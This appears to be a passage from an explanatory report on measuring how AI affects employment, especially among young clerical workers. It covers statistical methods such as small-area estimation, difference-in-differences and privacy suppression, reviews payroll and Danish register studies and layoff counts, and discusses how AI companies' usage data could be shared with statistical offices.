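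Suppose the capital region has 12 districts, with 100 young women interviewed in each. If about 5% are clerks, a direct estimate has a standard error of 2.7 points. If the true shares typically differ from the predictions by 1 point, γ is 1 ÷ (1 + 7.1), or 0.12. With no extra interviews, the combined estimate has a typical error of about 0.9 points, a third of the direct estimate's.

That improvement is an average over districts, and the estimate for a district that departs from the pattern can be much worse. For example, if a large insurance office in one district replaces its typists, the clerical share among young women there might fall from 5% to 2%. Even if the survey gets exactly 2%, but the model still predicts 5%, the combined estimate will be 0.12 × 2% + 0.88 × 5% = 4.6%, so a fall of 3 points appears as a fall of 0.4. Refitting the model to the new survey would capture much of a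 fall that happened everywhere, so the method mainly shrinks local differences, which a disaggregated baseline is supposed to reveal.

Old predictors increase this risk. *A Partial Fay-Herriot Model for Small Area Estimation* (Schirripa Spagnolo, Salvati and Fabrizi, 2026) estimates consumption per person in Mozambique's districts from a survey and a large set of overlapping census variables. It condenses those variables into a few components chosen for their link with the survey outcome, which gives smaller errors than the standard model in simulations. This is a sensible way to build a baseline of living standards, but a census held before generative AI spread can't show which districts have changed since. Where there are no good predictors, statisticians can use data from neighbouring districts to inform each district's estimate. *Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation*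 (2026) discusses this approach for low- and middle-income countries. The estimates would then spread the insurance office's losses across the districts around it.

Predictors can also make districts appear to differ when they don't. If the office predicts clerical employment from each district's AI exposure score, the combined estimates will tend to vary with exposure even where there are too few interviews to confirm that relationship. If an analyst then used those estimates to test whether exposed districts lost more jobs, the result would partly reflect the model's predictions rather than the interviews.

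Very small samples cause a further problem, because V is itself an estimate. With 30 interviews and a true share of 5%, there is about a one in five chance of finding no clerks. The usual formula then gives a variance of zero, so γ becomes 1 and the combined figure is based entirely on the direct estimate, even though the data there are the least reliable. Statisticians avoid this by smoothing the variances across districts. Publishing the direct estimates and the weights next to the combined figures would let readers see how much of each number came from interviews in that district.

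### Searching through many cells

The chance of a false alarm rises quickly as an office tests more cells. If it tests 40 independent cells at the usual 5% error rate and nothing has changed in any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%.

Small samples make the false alarms harder to tell from real changes. Suppose clerical employment has fallen by half a point in 10 of 100 cells and hasn't changed in the other 90, and each cell has 1,200 respondents, as in the example. With a 7% chance of detecting each real fall, the office can expect to find 0.7 of them. It can also expect about 2.3 false ones, since half of the false alarms are apparent falls. Roughly three in four of the falls it reported would therefore be spurious. An estimated fall has to be at least 2.1 points to count as significant, so any real fall the office detected would look more than four times as large as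 it was.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With a hundred cells, an estimate must then be about 3.5 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, to count as significant. The multiplier in the formula rises from 2.8 to 4.3, and the smallest detectable change among the young women in the capital rises to 4.7 points. A drop of that size would eliminate nearly all their clerical jobs. A milder correction limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, say to 10%, which suits an office looking for leads to check in the next round.

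Choosing the main comparison in advance largely avoids this problem. Meng and Chen specified their two main periods in a time-stamped plan, and they label the comparisons they added after seeing results as exploratory. They don't adjust their margins of error for the number of comparisons, so readers should be cautious about an isolated striking result among their many breakdowns. The example country's office could test young clerks in the capital at the ordinary 5% level and apply a correction to all other cells.

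### Cells that privacy rules hide

Statistical offices also withhold cells that contain very few people, with the minimum often set somewhere between three and ten. If a payroll register lists two young female clerks in a district and the office publishes their average wage, each can work out what the other earns. Hiding that cell may not be enough. If the table still shows 13 female clerks in total and 11 aged 30 or over, readers can find the hidden number by subtraction, so the office has to hide a second cell as well.

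Suppressing small counts can hide job losses, because a count that falls below the threshold is no longer published. Suppose ten districts each had 12 young female clerks in 2022, and the statistics office withholds any count below 10. By 2026, the count has dropped to 8 in five districts and stayed at 12 in the other five. The total has fallen from 120 to 100, but an analyst who used only the districts with published counts in both years would see 60 clerks each year and report no change.

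Meng and Chen compared employment by industry using American administrative data, keeping only combinations of industry and state with published figures for all three age groups in every quarter. These cover 83% of employment. Anthropic's usage data also leave out tasks with fewer than a minimum number of queries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues coded occupations as zero if all their tasks fell below that minimum, so rare use can look like no use.

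Using larger cells leaves fewer gaps but makes the groups harder to tell apart. The office can do better by letting approved researchers analyse the full records in a secure facility and checking their results before release. In the ten-district example, the researchers could publish the 17% fall for the region without revealing the number of clerks in any district.

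## Testing whether AI caused a change

A large enough survey can show that fewer young women in the capital work as clerks than in 2022, but not why. Employers may have bought AI tools, or a bank may have closed half its branches. To separate such explanations, economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar, less affected one.

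### The basic calculation

Suppose a statistical office sets employment in 2022 to 100 for both exposed and less exposed jobs. By 2026, employment has fallen to 88 in the exposed jobs and to 95 in the others.

estimated effect = (88 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −7 points

The less exposed jobs represent what would have happened to the exposed ones without AI. If a recession caused a 5-point loss in both groups, subtracting one group's change from the other's removes that loss. The remaining 7 points measure AI's effect only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI (the parallel trends assumption) and if AI did not affect the less exposed jobs.

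Exposed jobs may already have been falling behind other jobs, for example because banks were moving customers to phone apps. If exposed jobs would have lost 4 points relative to the others without AI, only 3 of the 7 points could be due to AI. The office can't detect this trend without data from before 2022. The table shows three possible pasts that fit the 2022 and 2026 figures equally well.

| Exposed jobs in 2018 | Less exposed jobs in 2018 | Relative change for exposed jobs, 2018–2022 | Left for AI by 2026 if that trend continued |
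|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 96 | 0 | −7 |
| 100 | 96 | −4 | −3 |
| 92 | 96 | +4 | −11 |

A country that ran its first survey in 2022 can't tell which of these it went through, and a larger sample in 2026 wouldn't help. Even a 2018 survey leaves some doubt, because using it means assuming that the earlier trend would have continued. If the exposed jobs lost their 4 points in a single bank merger in 2019, there was no trend to continue, and the full 7 points remain to be explained. Yearly or monthly data would show whether the loss was sudden or gradual.

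Adding older workers to the comparison can remove shocks that hit an occupation at every age. Suppose the figures above describe young workers, and older workers' employment fell to 97 in exposed jobs and 99 in the others. Subtracting this 2-point gap from the young workers' gap leaves 5 points. The subtraction also removes any harm AI did to older workers, so the result measures only the extra effect on the young.

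Meng and Chen made this kind of comparison for the United States. They found that the number of young workers in exposed jobs fell about 12% behind the comparison group but hardly changed in absolute terms. It would therefore be wrong to report that 12% of young people's jobs were lost.

### Young workers in American payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort occupations into fifths by AI exposure and follow the same firms every month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. If both groups had started at 100, they would have ended at about 89 and 110, which gives the 19% shortfall they report. Growth in less exposed jobs accounts for nearly half of the 21-point gap.

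Successive versions of the paper gave headline figures of 13%, 16% and 19%, but the third uses a different measure. The first two came from regressions that adjust for shocks to each firm, while the 19% is a simple comparison. On the simple comparison, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The firm-adjusted estimates were more sensitive to how the researchers processed the data.

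The gap opened because of changes in hiring. Departures slowed across the labour market after 2022, and among young workers they slowed at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. If mass dismissals had caused the gap, departures from the most exposed jobs would have slowed less, or risen.

The link with AI is clearest in data on how people use Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users mostly delegate tasks to Claude, but not in those where they mostly work alongside it. Employment growth among young workers was roughly 10% weaker in occupations one standard deviation higher in delegation, and this association weakened with workers' age.

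The payroll data are also large enough to break down by gender and region, which reveals differences that a single national figure would hide. Employment fell more steeply for young women than for young men, because more of the women worked in the exposed jobs that were shrinking. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, young people's employment fell about three times as much in the West (21%) as in the South (7%), with declines of about 13% in the Northeast and 9% in the Midwest.

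Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early, descriptive indicators and say they don't estimate a causal effect.

### Interest rates, overhiring and other explanations

American interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, so timing alone can't separate their effects. To test whether interest rates explained the gap between the most and least AI-exposed fifths, Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for a measure of how strongly each occupation responds to rates. Jobs that respond strongly, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. The gap remained about 18 points after the adjustment.

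In a separate note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that interest rates affect overall employment but consider them a poor explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. Their test relies on a measure that comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected offices. The gap kept widening after rates had peaked, which is stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation.

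A harder objection is that technology companies overhired during the pandemic and then cut back. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly. But the pandemic boom extended beyond technology. Among young workers, the most exposed fifth of occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost about 30 points by June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the first 13 points of that loss to the end of the boom, which returned exposed jobs to roughly their old relative position by November 2022. They argue that if the boom explained everything, the decline should have stopped there, but exposed jobs lost another 17 points.

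This argument depends on having data from 2018 and 2019. An analyst whose records began in mid-2020 would see a 30-point fall but could not tell that 13 points of it only reversed a recent gain.

The conclusion also depends on what one assumes would have happened without AI. The exposed jobs lost roughly 5 points a year relative to the others between mid-2020 and November 2022, and have continued to do so at roughly the same rate since. If the earlier decline would have continued in a straight line without AI, then AI caused none of the later decline. The researchers' reading is more plausible, because a pandemic boom is unlikely to take six years to unwind, but the decline was on average no faster after ChatGPT's release than before it.

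The result weakens most after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, which cuts the 18-point gap to 9. Some of the gap could come from other troubles in the graduate job market, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or education could be part of how AI has its effect, if chatbots are best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. The data can't separate these explanations, because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. It seems fair to put the gap between 9 and 18 points, but AI's contribution is still unknown.

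The result does not depend on a single set of exposure scores. With five other sets, young people's employment still fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth of jobs and grew in the least exposed fifths. However, *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) finds that exposure measures vary substantially in how well they predict who adopts AI. Measures focused on language models, like the main one in the payroll study, predict adoption less well than those based on AI's benchmark results. Random errors in a score usually make more and less exposed groups look more alike, so they are more likely to hide an effect than to create one. A score that mainly picks out graduate jobs is a more serious problem, because it can make a slump in graduate jobs look like an effect of AI.

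The size of the decline may also be specific to the firms in the sample. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large official survey, which is within the margin of error. The two sources closely match for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, but differ sharply for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of the difference. Young people may also have moved to small or new firms that the payroll sample mostly misses.

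### What Danish registers add

Exposure scores don't record whether an employer uses AI. Danish researchers can find out by linking survey answers to official records of each person's job and pay. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and matched their answers to monthly records going back to 2008. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including office clerk, journalist and software developer.

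Their method extends the two-date comparison to every month:

outcome = the person's usual level + the average change in their occupation + the gap between AI users and non-users that month

The gap is set to zero in November 2022. If it is flat before that date and changes afterwards, AI is a plausible cause.

Chatbot users whose employers encouraged the tools earned about 9% more than comparable non-users without such encouragement. The older records show that these users already earned more before ChatGPT existed, and that the premium did not grow. Without those records, a 2024 survey would suggest that AI raises pay. Humlum and Vestergaard rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2% in the first two years. The method can detect changes, since it did detect that chatbot users became more likely to move into new occupations.

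The share of early-career workers in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use explain at most about a quarter of the decline. Across the 11 occupations, the share fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use. If the early-career share at those workplaces had fallen by a third of a point, the most the margin of error allows, they would have contributed 0.14 points to the decline.

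This evidence is strong, but it may understate AI's effect. About 40% of workers had used chatbots on the job even where employers didn't encourage it, and active initiatives almost doubled that share. Suppose universal use would reduce employment by 4%, and losses are proportional to use. Employment would then fall by 3.2% where 80% of workers use chatbots and by 1.6% where 40% do, a difference of 1.6 points. The study could miss this difference because it only rules out those above 2%. It could also miss firms that stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.

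*Prompting Change*, a set of June 2026 slides by economists at Denmark's central bank (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), reaches a different result with similar records. It compares firms that first adopted AI in 2023 with firms of similar size in the same industry that never did. The data cover about 4,000 firms and 800,000 workers from 2018 to 2025. Over two years, adopters' employment fell to about 8% below its earlier trend, while average wages stayed flat. The shortfall came from reduced hiring and was concentrated among people under 30 and the highly educated.

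A firm can fall below trend while still adding jobs. If a firm of 100 people had been adding 5 a year but now adds only 1, after two years it has 102 employees instead of the expected 110, which is 7% below trend. The bank's economists extend each firm's own trend from before 2023, so a firm that had grown unusually fast would show a shortfall as soon as its growth returned to normal. Comparing it with similar firms removes only the part of the slowdown that they shared. When the economists reweighted the non-adopters to resemble the adopters in size, pay and hours, the estimate rose to about 14%, so the direction of the result looks more certain than its size.

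The two Danish studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in exposed occupations about chatbots and used records up to December 2024. Bonin and colleagues used a survey of firms about AI in general, had another year of records, defined adopters by the date of first adoption, and left later adopters out of the comparison group. Neither study found any economy-wide loss. Bonin and colleagues suggest that AI is spreading slowly enough that people whom adopters don't hire can find work elsewhere.

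Other Nordic results are similarly mixed. A brief from Aarhus University, *AI and Its Impact on Jobs, Skill Requirements, and Wages*, reports a significant drop in employment among young Danes in highly exposed professions but no fall in the total number of jobs. In Norway, according to the university NTNU, researchers using data going back to 2015 found the same pattern among young workers, but the effects were too small to be statistically significant.

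Comparisons of firms elsewhere in Europe have found little sign of job losses. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) finds that adopting AI made European firms about 4% more productive without reducing employment. Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026) describes a comparison of firms that use AI with firms that don't. Almost 90% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 60% of firms with fewer than ten. A raw comparison of users and non-users would therefore partly compare large firms with small ones.

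### Yale's tracking of the whole labour market

The Budget Lab at Yale regularly checks American survey data for signs of disruption from AI. NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* describes two of the lab's tests. The researchers check whether the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI have changed since ChatGPT's release, and whether unemployed people increasingly come from exposed jobs. They found no clear change in either.

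Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (October 2025) reported that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change began before AI was widespread at work. A later update, described in Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, still found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. The update compares current changes with those during the spread of computers in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s, which requires decades of earlier data.

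Yale's tracking is good evidence against mass displacement but weak evidence about beginners, because a large loss for a small group would be hard to see in national shares. In the payroll study, workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them had jobs in the two most exposed fifths in 2022. A 19% shortfall among young workers in those exposed jobs amounts to about 1% of all employment. Meng and Chen's reanalysis of a Yale comparison also supports this conclusion, since it could not exclude even the extreme case.

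### Why the results differ, and the data behind them

| Study | Data | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Monthly payrolls with age and job title, from 2018 | Young people in more and less exposed jobs | 19% shortfall |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Worker survey linked to monthly records of pay and hours | Chatbot users and workplaces that encourage use with others | No average effect above 2% |
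| Bonin and colleagues | Firm survey linked to monthly employment records | Firms that adopted AI in 2023 with firms that never did | About 8% below trend |
| Yale Budget Lab | National household survey | All workers, by exposure | No clear link |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies compare. If AI leads every employer in an occupation to hire fewer beginners, including employers that haven't adopted it, comparing occupations will show the decline but comparing firms won't. Humlum and Vestergaard call this the "missing intercept". They consider it small, partly because their 11 occupations have kept a stable 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark. But if adopters cut jobs and their competitors hire the same people, comparing firms will show a loss even though total employment hasn't changed. This would fit the central bank economists' results.

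Few low-income countries could repeat any of these studies in full. The payroll study requires a company or agency that processes millions of salaries and records job titles. The Danish studies require an identification number that links a person's survey answers to their job history. Denmark's statistics office can also send questionnaires to a digital mailbox that every Dane has. Neither payroll records nor job histories would cover informal workers. Yale's approach is the easiest to copy because it needs only a household survey, but the survey has to run regularly and must have started well before 2022.

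### Evidence from India and other countries

*AI and the Job Market* (Lorica, 2026) collects findings from several countries that resemble the American pattern. In South Korea, most of the fall in youth employment since 2022 was in highly exposed industries, while employment of people in their fifties grew in many of the same sectors. In Canada, people looking for exposed jobs have become less likely to find one than people looking for unexposed jobs, but workers still leave both kinds of job at similar rates. In India, IT firms are much more likely to report a decline in entry-level hiring than in senior hiring. The Indian result relies on firms' own reports and doesn't cover the great majority of Indian workers, who work outside IT.

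The Isaac Centre for Public Policy, at Ashoka University in India, has tried a design that can include poorer countries. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Labor Market Shock*, Paul, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) combine AI exposure scores with ILO employment shares for 133 countries and relate the result to national unemployment from 2010 to 2024, which includes more than a decade before ChatGPT. But unemployment rates don't count people who move straight into informal work. More exposed countries are also richer, so any other shock that affected rich and poor countries differently after 2022 could look like an effect of AI.

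The Danish method could mislead in places where firms work for foreign clients. If an American insurer installs a chatbot and cancels its contract with a Manila call centre that uses no AI, the lost jobs are recorded among local non-adopters, which makes AI adoption look good for employment. To avoid this, a researcher would need to know what AI each centre's clients had adopted.

In the example country, the statistical office could still compare clerks with shop workers if it had surveys from, say, 2018, 2022 and 2026. This rough comparison would at least show whether clerical work was already declining. Asking employers in the capital whether they replaced clerks who left would add some evidence about the cause.

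### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

One can also count the job cuts that employers themselves attribute to AI, rather than infer the cause from comparisons. The figures that newspapers usually quote come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. According to CME Group (2026), the monthly count covers corporate layoff announcements and draws on mass layoff data from state labour departments. CME Group advises caution, partly because the count doesn't separate cuts planned for the near future from later ones.

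The table compares the first 11 months of 2025 and 2026. Its figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025), Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, and a Chinese news summary, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

| January to November | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |
| Attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 | +160% |
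| Attributed to anything else | 1,116,127 | 550,117 | −51% |
| AI's share of the total | 4.7% | 20.6% | +15.9 points |

Employers have attributed 214,218 job cuts to AI since 2023, when they first gave it as a reason. AI-attributed cuts have risen steeply while other cuts have halved. Employers may be replacing more people with AI or giving a new reason for cuts they would have made anyway, and the totals fit both explanations. Government cuts account for more than half of the overall decline, so relabelling can't be the main reason other cuts fell.

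The monthly figures are very uneven. AI accounted for 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 1,300 in October and 20,992 in November. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that more employers outside technology linked cuts to automation in November. Ohio-based Procter & Gamble said that month that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November and employers in Ohio announced 15,790, so this plan probably explains much of the rise. Some of those jobs will not be cut until 2030, and others may never be cut.

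The counts also leave out positions that companies never open, which, as Lorica points out, do not appear in layoff announcements or unemployment claims. If employers hire fewer clerks than leave, clerical jobs disappear without layoffs. This omission is serious because the payroll study and the central bank economists both find that the adjustment comes through hiring. Layoff announcements also miss informal workers, who can lose their jobs by not getting a call the next morning, and workers abroad whose American clients cancel a contract.

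### The evidence of "AI washing"

Critics accuse some employers of AI washing, or blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes. A company with falling sales has a reason to do this, since investors may prefer to hear about efficiency. Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It* reports that American technology firms announced 81,747 layoffs in the first quarter of 2026 and attributed nearly half to AI, but that some analysts consider automation a catch-all excuse.

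The evidence for AI washing is mostly indirect. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no impact from it over the previous three years. In the payroll data, departures did not rise in exposed jobs. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) also contrasts employers' explanations with labour data that don't support them.

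This evidence does not prove that any particular employer gave a false reason. A few hundred large companies could cut tens of thousands of jobs because of AI without changing national statistics or the typical executive's answer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite suggestive evidence from California that layoffs were higher among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.

Employers can also understate AI's role. Amazon has cut more than 30,000 jobs since October 2025 while investing heavily in AI, but said it wanted to reduce bureaucracy, according to Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*. A count of AI-related job cuts based on employers' stated reasons would exclude these, whether or not AI contributed to them.

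An employer's explanation is more credible if it specifies which work AI has taken over. Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour data firm Lightcast advise employers to specify this in their plans. An outsider could then check whether the software was in use before the layoffs and whether the company later advertised the same jobs again, perhaps in another country. An insurer that dismisses 100 claims clerks after a year of processing claims with AI has a much stronger case than one that has only announced an AI strategy.

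### A checklist for published claims

1. **What changed, and for whom?** A group can fall behind others while its own employment grows.
2. **Did anyone measure AI use?** An exposure score shows what AI could do, and a layoff announcement gives the employer's explanation.
3. **How far back do the data go?** Look for several years before November 2022, preferably including some before the pandemic.
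4. **Is the comparison group similar, and did AI leave it alone?** Former clerks who take shop jobs change the figures for shops too.
5. **What else happened to the same people?** Interest rates, pandemic hiring and a weak graduate job market are the usual candidates in rich countries. Drought, conflict or a lost export contract may matter more elsewhere.
6. **If the finding is "no effect", how large an effect could the study have missed?** The margin of error matters more than the word "insignificant".
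7. **Who is missing from the data?** Check for informal workers, small firms and people whom nobody hired.
8. **Has the headline number changed between versions?** If so, check whether the researchers also changed how they calculate it.

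## Obtaining company data and keeping the measurements going

Testing the claim about young clerks requires both payroll records, which show who lost a job, and chatbot logs, which show AI use. Neither source covers both, and different organisations hold them.

### What providers and statistical offices each know

AI providers have records of where, when and for what people use their products, so they can measure past use. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) includes monthly charts from July 2024 onwards, which show that work was the main use of consumer ChatGPT accounts in India until early 2025, when other uses overtook it. Interviews in 2026 couldn't have recovered this history, because few people remember what they typed two years earlier. Work now accounts for about 35% of Indian messages, compared with about 30% worldwide. The report also ranks Indian states, with Telangana and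 Karnataka making the most use of OpenAI's coding tools.

Providers know very little about anyone who doesn't use their products. Suppose a provider counts 300,000 active accounts in the example country's capital region, which has 2 million adults. If every user has one account, 15% of adults use the product. If one user in five has a second account, the figure is 12.5%. The provider can't tell from either figure whether the remaining adults are clerks, farmers or students, or whether they use a rival product.

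Changes in account use are also hard to interpret. If a young clerk stops using her account, she may have lost her job, switched to another chatbot or received a business account from her employer. A labour force survey that covers work, hours, pay and AI use in the same interview can distinguish these cases.

### Joining the two kinds of data

The easiest way to join them is for companies to publish totals, which a statistical office can set beside its own figures for the same region and month. OpenAI protects users by publishing only aggregated data after a delay, and by using differential privacy. This technique adds random noise to each number, so that nobody can work out from the results whether a particular person is in the data. For a simple count, a common version of the method gives:

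typical noise = √2 × (the most one person can add to the count) ÷ ε

Here ε is the privacy setting, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If each person counts once and ε is 0.1, the typical noise is about 14 people. To publish 12 monthly counts with the same protection for the whole year, the company has to divide ε among them, which raises the noise in each month to about 170 people. That is an error of under 1% for a region with 25,000 female users under 30, but more than 40% for a district with 400. The noise is the same size for India and Burundi, so the relative error is largest for small countries and small cells.

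Matching totals by region can also suggest a link where none exists, and no privacy setting can fix this. For example, AI use and clerical job losses might both be highest in the capital because students there use chatbots and a bank there has closed branches. A country with ten regions has only ten pairs of numbers, which makes it hard to tell such a coincidence from a real effect.

Approved researchers can get more detail through secure access, with the same checks on results as for payroll records. With a provider's logs, they could count requests for typing and customer correspondence in the capital each week, then repeat the count with a different definition of work. Software can sort the conversations into categories so that nobody reads them. Conversations can still identify people after account names are removed, since a clerk may paste in a letter with a customer's name and address.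 The provider usually decides who gets access, so it could turn down a study that might embarrass it. Even complete access to one provider's logs wouldn't show what happened to a user's job.

The third option is to link each person's survey answers to her usage records. At the end of an interview, the respondent can agree to share a summary of her account activity, such as the number of messages each month by type of task. The statistical office keeps the link between the two but never sees her conversations, and the company never sees her survey answers. Of these methods, only this one connects a person's AI use with her own job and income.

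Linking survey answers to company records only for people who consent can leave a small sample. In the example survey, 1,200 respondents are young women in the capital. If 20% of them use AI and a third of those consent, the office gets 80 linked records. Those 80 women may also differ from the users who refuse. If the women who consent send an average of 30 messages a week and those who refuse send 12, the true average among users is 18, and the linked records overstate it by two thirds. Asking every respondent how often she uses AI lets analysts correct part of this error, because they can compare the women who consented with those who refused.

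For a low-income country, published totals are the realistic starting point. A trial in the capital could then link a few hundred people's answers about their AI use to their records, mainly to find out how well the two match.

### The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments

On 19 February 2026, at an international AI summit in New Delhi, India's technology minister announced that leading AI companies had promised to publish usage data. *The Big Picture* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists 11 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. *India AI Summit*, by the Indian think tank CPPR, puts the number at 13.

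India's IT ministry said the first commitment is meant to "generate evidence that supports policymaking" on jobs, skills, productivity and economic transformation, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Kumar (2026) writes in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework* that companies promised "statistical insights" from anonymised and aggregated usage data, which they can share directly or through international collaborations. The Asia Group adds that the companies are to develop richer measures of how AI spreads through the global economy.

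The deadline is the next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027. Companies are expected to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, under which AI developers publicly describe their own practices.

The commitments are voluntary, and the word "insights" is vague. A company could meet its commitment by publishing one chart of worldwide use or a monthly table for every district in Kenya.

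Three of the signatories publish figures that compare countries, but little of this is due to the pledge. Microsoft and Anthropic had already begun in 2025, and OpenAI launched Signals in the month of the summit. Microsoft has since published editions for the first and second quarters of 2026, and researchers have used Anthropic's country figures covering a week in February. A regular series from Meta would add the most in places like Brazil, where nearly as many people have used Meta's WhatsApp assistant as ChatGPT.

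Several things are missing if statistical offices are to rely on the promised data:

- **Common definitions.** The three companies' existing measures use different units, and the pledge sets no shared one.
- **An audit.** An outsider can't check whether a company removed automated accounts, or placed users in the right country when they connect through a foreign server.
- **Small countries.** Microsoft's single figure for eight East African countries would satisfy a promise of aggregated data, but none of the eight could use it as a baseline.
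- **Other developers.** Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, reports that China was all but absent from the summit. The listed signatories don't include DeepSeek, so the promised data would miss its users.

The second commitment, on testing AI systems in more languages and cultural contexts, could also help with measurement. Analysts need such tests to interpret survey answers about which languages people read.

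### Should companies have to give researchers access?

The main argument for legally requiring companies to report data is that a voluntary series can stop at any time, leaving a permanent gap in the baseline. Companies that report voluntarily also choose which figures to release, and they have a commercial interest in high adoption and few reports of harm. A law could also set common definitions, which no company can impose on its competitors, and require every large provider to submit the same table.

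Existing laws offer precedents for obtaining company data. Many countries' statistics laws require businesses to answer official surveys and require the statistical office to keep their answers confidential. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms to study certain risks to society, though it wasn't designed for studying AI's effects on jobs.

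Privacy is the most serious objection, since people tell chatbots about their health, their debts and their employers. But most questions about employment can be answered with counts by region, month and type of task, which companies can produce without anyone outside seeing a message. Privacy is still a serious objection to sharing individual records, especially where a government might use them to find its critics. A law could reduce that danger by requiring companies to hand over only aggregated counts, and by restricting any more detailed research to an independent body that can't pass records to the police.

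Companies also object that usage figures would help their competitors. Publishing the figures six months late would make them less useful for planning a sales campaign but hardly less useful for a baseline. The office could also publish only a combined total for at least three providers. With only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's, whereas with three, each learns only the sum of the other two. In a country where one company has nearly all the users, pooling offers little protection, and the government would have to decide whether the public interest outweighs the company's.

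Cost is a weaker objection for large companies than for small ones. A provider with hundreds of millions of users already counts them to plan its computing capacity, so producing a quarterly table in a fixed format would be a small extra task. A start-up such as Soket might need to take an engineer off other work, but a minimum user threshold would exempt it with little loss of information. Running a secure research facility costs far more than producing a table, which is a reason to keep it for questions that researchers can't answer with tables.

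The hardest problem for a low-income country is enforcement. Most of the large providers are American, and the White House official Michael Kratsios said at the summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", Perrigo reports. Malawi could pass an access law, but a company could ignore it or withdraw its product at little cost. Companies don't want to lose the EU market, but a European law might produce data only on Europeans. Once a company had written the software to produce a European table, producing the same table for Malawi would cost very little, so poorer countries would have a stronger case for requesting it.

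Requiring large providers to supply aggregate tables therefore seems easier to justify than requiring them to give access to individual records. The most urgent rule would be narrower still, requiring companies only to preserve monthly totals by region and type of task for every month since November 2022, even if they don't publish them yet. This would save the only available record of early AI use in many countries without making companies keep anyone's old conversations.

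Better evidence has broad support, including within the AI companies. In July 2026, more than 200 researchers and economists called for deeper research on AI's economic effects and for new institutions to deal with them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026). The signatories included OpenAI's finance chief, Google DeepMind's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Anton Korinek, an organiser who works on Anthropic's economic research team, warned that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". These companies could act on that warning by releasing their old monthly totals now.

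### National and international monitoring

The United Kingdom has gone furthest in setting up a dedicated body. The government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (January 2026) concluded that the evidence did not yet clearly answer many of the most important policy questions. In June 2026, the government launched the AI Economics Institute, a joint organisation of the Treasury and the technology department, with the Nobel Prize-winning economist Simon Johnson as chair.

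The UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026) describes the institute's plans to build dashboards on AI adoption and its effects across regions, sectors and demographic groups. The institute will also look into obtaining private usage data and linking them with public records. These plans are close to the disaggregated monitoring that the example country needs, but the government has not yet committed to linking the data.

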